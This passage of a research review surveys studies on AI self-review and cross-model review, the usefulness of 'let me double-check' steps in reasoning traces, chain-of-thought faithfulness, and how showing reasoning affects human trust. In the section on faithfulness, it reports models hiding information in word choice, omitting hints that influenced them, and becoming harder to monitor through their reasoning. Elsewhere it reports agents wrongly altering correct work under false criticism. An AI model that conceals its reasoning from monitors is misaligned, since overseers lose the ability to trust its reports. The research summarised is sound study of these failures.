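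Self-review did better, however, for someone who sees only whether an answer passed. It accepted 41 answers, of which 34 (83%) were right, while cross-model review accepted 72, of which 51 (71%) were right. A pass from a reviewer that rejects many answers is rarer than a pass from a lenient one, but it is stronger evidence that the answer is right. The programmer needs these percentages, having only a note saying that the patch passed and no record of what the reviewer usually rejects. For a system that revises whatever the reviewer rejects, cross-model review is the better choice because false rejections do more harm.

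The gap between the two rejection rates, a reviewer's equivalent of discrimination in a person, was almost the same for self-review (51 points) and cross-model review (54 points). The cross-model reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, scored clearly higher on d′ (about 2.2 against 1.4), a signal-detection measure that gives more weight to rates near 0% or 100%. It was certainly the more cautious critic, but how much better it was at telling right from wrong depends on the measure used.

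This is one small pilot, with one author model, one kind of problem and one round of revision. The improvement from 52 to 64 and the difference in false rejection are statistically solid. The improvement from 52 to 58 and the difference between the final scores of 58 and 64 are not, so Tanveer doesn't claim that cross-model review beats self-review on accuracy. Because of a limit on text length, the reviewers received only the end of long solutions, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews broke off and counted as acceptances, so it may have caught more errors than the table shows. The reviewers also differed in ability as well as family, and the paper's title attributes the result to ability. Cross-model review used about five times as much text per problem as answering alone, so a fair comparison would be with a majority vote among five separate answers.

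*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a similar effect of model family. It used 37 models and nine sets of problems, and had models judge their own answers, those of other models in the same family and those of other families. It measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other families. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families and slightly worse at checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their answers while working. Judging by phrases such as "let me check", two of the reasoning families checked their work unprompted in 73%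 and 96% of their answers.

Some of the advantage of cross-family checking may be an artifact of averaging. A strong model checking its own work has few errors to catch, and they are hard to find. The models it checks from other families include many weaker ones, which make more errors that are easier to find. Cross-family checking would therefore look better even if family had no effect. Averaging less easily explains the link between similarity and accepted mistakes, though similar models are often similar in strength too.

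Lu and colleagues also found that self-checkers tend to accept their own wrong answers, which is the opposite of what Flash-Lite did. In a side test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (74% against 51% on average), while Gemini rated its own lower than GPT's (72% against 91%). Neither model was better at telling good patches from bad when the other model had written them. It would therefore be unwise to assume that self-review is always too lenient, or that making the reviewer more suspicious would correct it.

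### What a second pair of eyes adds

A different model may be more useful as an additional reviewer than as a replacement. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 Python programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and Claude itself, in a fresh session, then reviewed them. On a combined score for finding the planted errors and not raising others, GPT-5.4 got 32% and Claude 29%, not a significant difference. The smaller Gemini model got 24%.

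But the reviewers found partly different errors. In the runs that Song compared, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Only 35 of those 85 errors turned up in both reviews. This is good evidence that the second model added something, but weaker evidence that the benefit came from mixing models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well. On the 29 pieces of work where both comparisons were possible, they found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

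The reviewers weren't independent in the statistical sense either. If one reviewer's chance of catching an error hadn't depended on whether the other caught it, the mixed pair should have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and some errors are easy for all of them to miss. Even the best pair here missed 65 planted errors.

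Several details weaken the figures. The runs in the main comparison were among the better ones, and other pairs of runs found 45% to 57% of the errors when mixed and 30% to 42.7% when both came from Claude. A program matched comments to errors partly by shared words, which may have undercounted Claude's finds because the material was in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English. The records of Claude's reviews were also incomplete. The results support only the modest conclusion that a second strong model finds some things the first one misses. GPT-5.4 was far ahead on tutorials, but Claude alone had the highest score on code, 41% to GPT-5.4's 37%, so a developer who wants a second opinion on a patch can't rely on the average result.

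### A critic for the reviewer

Adding reviewers of the same kind seems to do little. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role and built up their system one step at a time on 105 programming problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No review | 77% |
| The author criticises and revises its own code | 77% |
| One separate reviewer | 77% |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% |
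| Three reviewers and a fourth that combines their verdicts | 82% |
| One reviewer and one critic of the review | 87% |

In the last method, the critic challenges the review instead of the code. The reviewer and critic argue until they agree, and the author changes nothing until then. On 500 repairs from real software projects, this method solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6% without review, and used about four and a half times as much text. The gains are worth having if the tasks matter, but on the first set the best method solved only about ten more problems than no review.

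The critic helped in one repair, where resetting a chart's axis in a plotting library wiped out the user's label settings. The author without review and the author with the panel of reviewers both added code to restore the settings after the reset. The reviewer in the new method at first made the same mistake, but the critic objected, and the author changed the reset itself so that it no longer wiped the settings. Only that patch passed the tests. In another repair, the exchange did harm. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, the critic let the question stand, and the author rewrote parts of the program unrelated to the task. The patch failed, though the 24-line version written without review had passed.

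The method did worst when the task was to write a review. Qiu and Gill tested four methods on 100 proposed changes to real software and scored each from 0 to 1 by how well its comments matched those of the human reviewers. One reviewer working alone scored 0.495, while the reviewer with a critic scored 0.457, the lowest of the four. In some cases the critic approved every vague worry the reviewer raised and added one of its own. In another case, the critic found a real bug but gave in when the reviewer answered confidently without pointing to any code, so the bug was left out of the final review. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus.

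They then changed one rule. A critic that disagreed had to cite the code that contradicted the review or say that it had only a concern. A reviewer facing a concern had to cite code that confirmed the problem or drop it. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of all. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because they wrote the rule after studying failures on the same 100 changes they tested it on. The idea behind the rule is still persuasive, because the first version rewarded agreement, and two copies of a model can agree without either looking at the code.

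### When every reviewer is wrong

Using reviewers from different model families doesn't prevent false consensus. In *CMIP-Forge*, Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that answers climate questions by writing and running its own analyses. A Claude model and a GPT model review each analysis and can ask for changes. Sometimes this worked well, as in a study of El Niño where a reviewer's objection led the agent to replace a measure that had unfairly penalised some climate models.

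At other times, both reviewers made the same false criticism, usually citing a physical rule that was plausible but wrong. The agent deferred to them and changed correct code into incorrect code, even though its instructions were to reject any criticism that its own measured results contradicted. Pantiukhin and colleagues consider such errors more dangerous than ordinary ones because they come from the step that should make the work reliable. They don't report how often this happened, so the case shows only that the failure is possible. In several of their demonstrations, the agent also finished with a reviewer's request for changes still open, so results reviewed by two models hadn't always been approved by both.

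Agents seem to vary enormously in how readily they give way. Flash-Lite ignored most of its false rejections. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in which correct work was falsely blamed for a later problem, for example in a colleague's message or a project file. The agent had good evidence for leaving the work alone but couldn't get the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to change nothing and ask for more information. The worst model damaged the work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often did damage even after finding the evidence in the work's favour. Most of the accusations didn't come from a reviewer, and the tasks were deliberately hard to resolve, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary review leads to damage.

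*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in widely used software in which more than 80 agents working on one program came to endorse a serious flaw that didn't exist. Ten of them were assigned only to review the finding, and all ten confirmed it. A fresh agent then built the program and ran a test with three cases, which showed that the flaw wasn't there. Every reviewer had accepted the same mistaken assumption, which rereading the argument couldn't expose, so an eleventh approval would have added almost no evidence.

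In a later search, the agents also unanimously rejected a flaw that turned out to be real. It was kept only because a person overruled them and had another agent look at it from a different angle. Agarwal counts about 135 rejected findings out of 171, and nobody checked most of the rejected ones, so the number of other real flaws among them is unknown. Review by a model from another family helped a little, finding mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that same-family reviewers had approved. This is one person's account of a method that kept changing as he used it, without a comparison group, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

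Forecasts show the same weakness. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Pro tasks. Before any attempt, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The agreement mostly reflected shared optimism, though it may impress a person who sees it.

Pantiukhin and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to support each criticism with evidence, such as a calculated value, and having a separate agent settle disputes by running a small experiment. In the shop's case, a reviewer who suspects slow payments would have to submit the slow-payment test with the objection, and its result would outweigh the opinions of any number of reviewers on either side.

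## When a model shows itself checking, does the check do anything?

The agent's reasoning also contains checks. Halfway down the page, the programmer may read "Wait, let me double-check", then a few lines going over the double click again, and then "Yes, that's correct." Unlike a review of the finished patch, a check made while the model is still working could change the patch it hands over. The programmer can't tell from the words whether this particular check could have changed the patch.

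*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a model confirming a wrong answer while checking its work. The model counts the ways to shelve three maths books and five English books when the books of each subject must stay together. It says it will double-check, reaches 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, and adds "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is right, but the two blocks of books can stand in only two orders, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. The printed example stops there, so the model may have caught the mistake later.

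### How researchers test a check

Most studies use one or more of these methods:

- Extracting answers. A second model marks every line of the trace that states an answer. Researchers then compare the answer before a check with the answer after it.
- Cutting the trace short. Researchers stop the trace after each sentence, add something like "Therefore, the final answer is", and record how probable each answer now is. Repeating this gives the probability of the final answer step by step.
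- Reading internal activity. A probe, which is a small program trained on the numbers inside the model, predicts the final answer before the text states it.
- Changing the text. Researchers alter a number in one step and see whether the answer changes.

The first method works on any full trace, but it misses cases where the model could have answered long before it wrote the answer. The others need control over the model, so researchers have mostly used them on models that anyone can download.

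### Most checks confirm

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) extracted answers from the traces of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 traces per model. It counted everything after the first stated answer as reflection. In over 90% of reflections, the answer stayed the same. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

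The 90% sounds damning, but a high rate of confirmation is what one would expect from good checks too. If the first answer is right, a sound check can only confirm it. It is more useful to ask how many of the errors disappear when the model keeps going. Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a small detector program spotted a first answer, and the last column below follows from their results:

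| Problem set | Right when stopped at the first answer | Right with the full trace | Net share of errors removed by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

On Math500, the easiest set, continuing removed about half of the errors. Some of the loss from stopping may come from the detector, which can mistake a passing remark for an answer, but some of these reflections were clearly useful. A gentler rule, which allowed more reflection on problems that seemed to need it, shortened the traces by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on average. That is a good trade for someone paying by the word, but it raised the error rate from 15.3% to 18.2%.

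Training on reflective text improved models mainly by making their first answers better. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on traces cut after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth stated answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and 0.3 points came from later corrections. Including more traces in which the model fixed a mistake made no clear difference. Kang and colleagues suspect that long traces help because they show several routes to the same solution. If so, a model can learn to write "let me double-check" from training that mostly improved its first answers.

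### Checks along the way

Counting only what follows the first answer leaves out checks of intermediate results, which may matter more. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these checks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, using GPT-5 to sort the reflective steps of four models into rethinking, where the model changes its approach, and rechecking, where it goes back over a result it already has. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the result.

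Long and colleagues then interrupted every recheck with a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points across three models, while the traces became 11% to 13% shorter. So the few rechecks that find something do matter. When they interrupted only rechecks that resembled earlier useless ones, two of the three models scored about half a point higher than with no interruption, and the third lost 0.9 points. Changes of half a point could easily be noise, but they suggest that many rechecks can be skipped if one can tell which.

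The share of useless rechecks depends on how one counts them. To build their stock of earlier examples, Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from another set of maths problems. GPT-5 labelled roughly 30% of these as necessary because they found or corrected an error, at least twice the share in the main analysis. The problems and the way of picking out rechecks both differed, so neither figure can be assumed to hold generally.

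Liu and colleagues found signs that at least some checks begin almost by chance, rather than because the model has found a reason for doubt. This may help explain why so many checks change nothing. They studied self-affirming reflections, which only affirm what the model has already written. When they restarted the model at the points where these reflections began, it sometimes started another check and sometimes carried on with the problem. The opening word, often "Wait", also tended to have a lower probability than in other reflections. When they blocked "wait" wherever its probability was low, the outputs of five models became 8% to 19% shorter with almost no change in accuracy.

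### The 1,704 steps that changed nothing

Performative steps are text that reads like deliberation after the model has in effect settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of problems. At the end of each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal layers and compared it with whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on about 62% of steps. By far the most common kind of mismatch was a step during which the probability barely moved, which they call a "confabulated step".

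They then examined 314 traces containing 1,704 such steps. The committed answer never changed, and in 90% of the steps the probability moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Li and colleagues reason that real checking would have led to a revision at least once.

But they had selected the steps for showing almost no change in the probability of the correct answer. If a check corrects a wrong answer, that probability jumps, so the step can't be among the 1,704. A careful check that finds no error leaves the probability flat, just as an empty one does. The result shows that models write a good deal of text without changing their answer. It doesn't show that all checking is empty, or even that these checks would have missed an error.

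A second experiment by Li and colleagues is more persuasive. They replaced the text of a flagged step with text from a different problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, no more than chance would explain, while the same replacement elsewhere in the trace lowered it by about 2 points. The models apparently made little use of the flagged steps. On one set of logic puzzles, though, replacing them lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

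They also cut traces short at flagged steps, and accuracy was higher than after a cut at a random point. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the flagged step at which the correct answer was most probable. Even with that choice, the advantage disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the comparison was a cut one or two steps away. Li and colleagues think the model was still computing its answer there.

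### Would the check have caught an error?

To learn whether a check could have changed the answer, one has to give it an error to catch. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did roughly this. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did so once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

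score = ½ × (size of the effect with earlier steps intact + size of the effect with earlier steps altered)

The second term makes this a fair test of checking. A step that repeats earlier work looks useless while that work is sound, but it may correct the answer when that work contains a mistake. In one example, a correct check came after altered numbers, but the model did not use it and gave the wrong answer. In another, the model used the check and gave the right answer.

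Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy in the model they tested this way. Zhao and colleagues scored every step instead of starting from those that show no change, so their results are better evidence that much of a trace has little influence. Most of Kimi's steps still had some measurable influence.

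The experiments gave conflicting results about which parts of a reasoning trace have little effect on the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps had more influence on average. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found most of the influence earlier in the trace. They cut traces after each sentence and looked for the largest jump in the model's confidence. A model from Google's Gemma family typically made this jump after 13% to 23% of the trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the text after the jump sounded like doubt and rechecking but hardly affected the answer.

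Here too, the result depends partly on the definition. If a late check overturned the answer, the biggest jump would usually come at that check, so the "commitment boundary" would move there. Scalena and colleagues also kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly improved the model's output, so their figures don't describe reasoning that failed.

When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion, because in the first case they also removed the later text, where the model might have detected the changes. When they altered half the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the later text did have some influence.

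### Does the text reflect what decided the answer?

A trace is faithful if its text reflects what determined the answer. Whether a check changed anything is a separate question, since a trace can truthfully record a check that found nothing. Suppose the shop's bug report was titled "Customers charged twice when double-clicking". The agent might take its whole explanation from that title, then write a page that seems to derive it from the code. The programmer would then think that the report and the code independently pointed to double clicks, when the agent's only evidence was the title.

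*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a trace can be unfaithful, and no single test catches all three. The model may have chosen its answer first and then written a justification. It may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

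The usual test for the first problem is to add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, is the best-known study of this kind, and later researchers cite it as evidence that models use such hints without acknowledging them. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to models that anyone can download and found the same kind of omission. The most and least faithful models differed by about 50 percentage points, but larger models weren't always more faithful. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 56.9% for faithfulness and its 32-billion-parameter relative 81.0%, while the much larger MiniMax-M2.5 scored 73.1%.

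The evidence is mixed on whether models' written reasoning is becoming more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention the hints that influenced them significantly more often than other models do. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was, and less likely to write down incriminating information. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. But they also report that Anthropic's own tests found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models.

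### A summary is weaker evidence than a trace

These experiments used full traces, but the programmer may well be reading a summary of the model's reasoning. A summary has all the weaknesses of the full trace, and it also leaves things out. It could reduce six rechecks that had no effect to "verified the fix", or omit the one line where the model noticed that slow payments might matter and then moved on. The reader can't tell how long a check was, what it covered or whether the answer changed along the way. Researchers also can't cut a summary off after each sentence to see what the model would have answered, because the model didn't produce its answer from the summary.

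Developers have reasons to withhold traces. Competitors could train models on them, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving raw, unsummarised traces to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, rather than to everyone. Without the raw text, outsiders can't repeat a developer's tests of faithfulness.

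Raw traces can be hard to read, however. When OpenAI published reasoning from misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals alone. A summary may well be the better way to learn what an agent proposes, but it is less direct evidence of how the agent got there, because it summarizes a trace that is itself only the agent's report of its reasoning.

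### What an imperfect trace is still good for

Palod, Kambhampati and their research group are the most sceptical about reading a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. In an earlier paper, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), the group questioned whether longer traces mean that a model is adapting its effort to harder problems. Counts of reflection support that doubt, since both Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues found more reflection on easier maths problems, where there was less to correct.

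Other researchers think a trace can be incomplete and still useful, especially when the model can't solve the problem without writing out steps. Some of the reasoning then has to pass through the text, where a reader has a chance of seeing it. The best support comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compared what a probe could predict about the final answer with what a second model could infer about it from the text so far.

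On general-knowledge questions, the probe predicted the model's answer well before the reader of the text did. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 was internally over 90% confident from the start, yet it went through all four options three times. On the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the reader improved at about the same rate. The average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For a second model, GPT-OSS 120B, the two gaps were closer in size, at 0.435 and 0.227.

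Some visible changes of mind were real too. On a question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 its reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched. Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations were a little over twice as frequent per step in traces where the model wasn't confident throughout as in traces where it was. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief seems too strong for a factor of two. Boppana and colleagues also found no reliable pattern in whether the words came before or after the internal shift.

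Li and colleagues object that, in their data, written reasoning helped most on the tasks where the text and the internal signal were furthest apart. But this correlation disappears without one set of planning problems. On those problems, the models got almost none right when they had to answer at once and over 94% right with written reasoning. Oddly, the internal signal still often pointed to the answer near the start of the trace. If a model had decided by then, it should have been able to give the answer at once, so the signal may be picking up something short of a decision.

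The two positions are compatible on the point that matters to the programmer. A model can need its written steps even if they don't accurately describe its reasons, so the steps are more useful for finding things to test than for reassurance. "Let me double-check" is very weak evidence that the patch is right, and it may even be a small sign that the model was unsure.

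## Does showing the reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A page of reasoning might show the programmer an assumption they know to be false, or a step that doesn't follow. But it might also just make the patch look better supported. Researchers test which happens more often by showing people AI answers with and without reasoning.

### What an answer does without any reasoning

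People may defer to an answer even when it comes with no reasoning, and any effect of showing the reasoning is additional. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured this deference in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could always write "I don't know" or leave a blank. Some could also get a brief answer from an AI model. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in written text, so the model's answers were nearly always made up.

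In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The three later experiments also recorded whether the answers were right. When no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. They gave wrong answers to roughly 45% of the questions without it and 89% with it. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answer when they knew, or could have guessed, the right one. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

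Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little, but people with the AI still got 14% to 17% right, a little over half as many as people without it.

People deferred much more here than in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, where they turned down most of the wrong advice that contradicted them. This is probably because those people had a judgement of their own, while few people know what colour the turtle is. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't test an AI that is usually right. Their figures show that people can defer this much, but not that they usually do.

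*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first study, 27 people worked out the missing panels of visual patterns. They chose an answer alone, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation, which was either a text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy was 37.0% when people answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence at the same three stages, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. So the explanation made people more confident in their answers without making the answers more accurate, although with 27 people a small improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

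### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

A programmer sometimes knows things that the agent doesn't, for example that the payment service has been slow all week. Showing the agent's reasoning could help by revealing what it didn't consider. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

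Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5, and participants could use ten past hiring decisions to work out what the employer wanted. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) saw the same two scores, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI couldn't see it. Personality fit had the most weight in the formula behind the right decisions, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

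Participants decided on each candidate twice, before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision. They never learned which decisions were correct. One group saw a message that the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. Another group also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and the rest saw three paragraphs, each giving a different reason.

| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
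|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI when only the person knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All the groups followed the AI less and made better decisions once they knew what it was missing. But people who saw reasoning still followed the AI's recommendations more than people who didn't, and their decisions improved less. These effects are reliable but small, since four points of extra agreement amounts to less than one candidate in 20. Three paragraphs of reasoning raised agreement no more than one did.

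The effect must be larger than four points on the candidates where participants initially disagreed with the AI, because they had often reached the AI's decision before seeing it, and reasoning could hardly raise agreement in those cases. If they initially disagreed on a third of the candidates, for example, a four-point effect overall would mean an effect of about 12 points on that third.

The shrinking gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. The gain is the accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus the accuracy on the first 20. Showing the reasoning could shrink it by lowering accuracy on the last 20, where the person has more information than the AI, or by raising accuracy on the first 20, where they have the same information. Chen and colleagues think both happened. If so, harm accounts for only part of the two- or three-point drop in the gain.

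Participants also didn't see Gemini's raw reasoning. The researchers had a model condense it into either three reasons that supported the final decision or one short line of argument with a clear conclusion. Both versions had to read as if the AI were still working things out. They are closer to summaries than to reasoning traces, and they probably left out much of the doubt that might have warned a reader.

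In one of the study's examples, the short text argued against a candidate with a 1 for education and a 3 for experience because the employer had once rejected someone with the same experience and a 4 for education. It left out that the employer had also hired someone with a 4 for education and only a 2 for experience, and had hired one of two past candidates with identical scores but rejected the other. Education and experience alone couldn't account for these decisions. A trace that dwelt on the contradictions might have led a reader to ask what else mattered, which was the one thing the participants knew that the AI didn't.

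### Summaries and full traces

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of a model's reasoning with full traces. In the study, 559 people worked on ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI model that was right on five of them. One group saw only the model's answers, and another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning. The rest saw the full trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

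| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Seeing summaries instead of only answers raised trust a little but did not change performance. This is the study's cleanest comparison because both groups used GPT-5. People who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only answers, yet they trusted the model about as much as the summary readers did. Someone who copied every answer would have solved five problems, and the full-trace group's scores were the closest to that.

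It isn't clear that the length of the traces caused the result. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues took the full traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the models may still write differently and make different kinds of errors. The button that hid the answer was another difference, although it would probably encourage people to think for themselves.

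People in every group overestimated their scores, despite being offered a bonus for an accurate estimate. The overestimate was largest with full traces, at 2.4 problems, because those people did worse without noticing. People's confidence in individual answers was also a weak guide to which were right, and neither summaries nor full traces improved it. On a 100-point scale, confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones by 6.5 points with the answer only, 6.2 with a summary and 4.7 with a full trace, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

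Among participants shown full traces, 35% said they had mostly accepted the AI's answers, compared with 27.5% of those shown summaries. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group said they had worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. About one in ten of the full-trace group found the trace too long or confusing, and one of them asked the model to shorten it, in effect turning it into a summary.

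### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with right and wrong answers separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment, 308 people answered eight two-choice questions about obscure facts. Before answering each question, they read a response from Theta, a fictional AI that was right half the time. The responses included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

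The explanations were strictly post hoc. For each question, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
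| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination is below zero without explanations because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Acceptance rose more for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report that difference as significant, so it may be due to chance.

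People also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale of 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Readers who see no difference in quality between justifications for right and wrong answers can't use them to tell which answers are right.

Links did better, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10, and this difference was statistically significant. Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When people clicked a link beside a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they ignored the links, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were all real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links could well have the opposite effect, because several participants took the mere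 presence of links as a sign of reliability.

When answers were wrong, adding an explanation undid most of the benefit of the links, raising agreement with them from 68.2% to 76.9%. This may be because readers who have a satisfying explanation feel less need to look further. People clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have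 been easier for other reasons.

### Logic problems on which explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues followed their small first study with two larger ones, with conflicting results. Both measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. Recovery is stricter than the catch rate because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't count. The AI was right on six problems out of ten, and 20 participants saw each kind of display.

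On visual puzzles, people who saw a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers (13 of 80). People who saw confidence scores, meaning the AI's estimated probability for each option, recovered from 37.5% (30 of 80). These counts are small, and the differences between the displays were not significant (p = .055). The two groups also had different mistakes to catch, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations, while a network called DCNet supplied the answers and scores.

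On LSAT problems, where GPT-5 was behind the predictions, the written explanations came out best:

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Confidence scores | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

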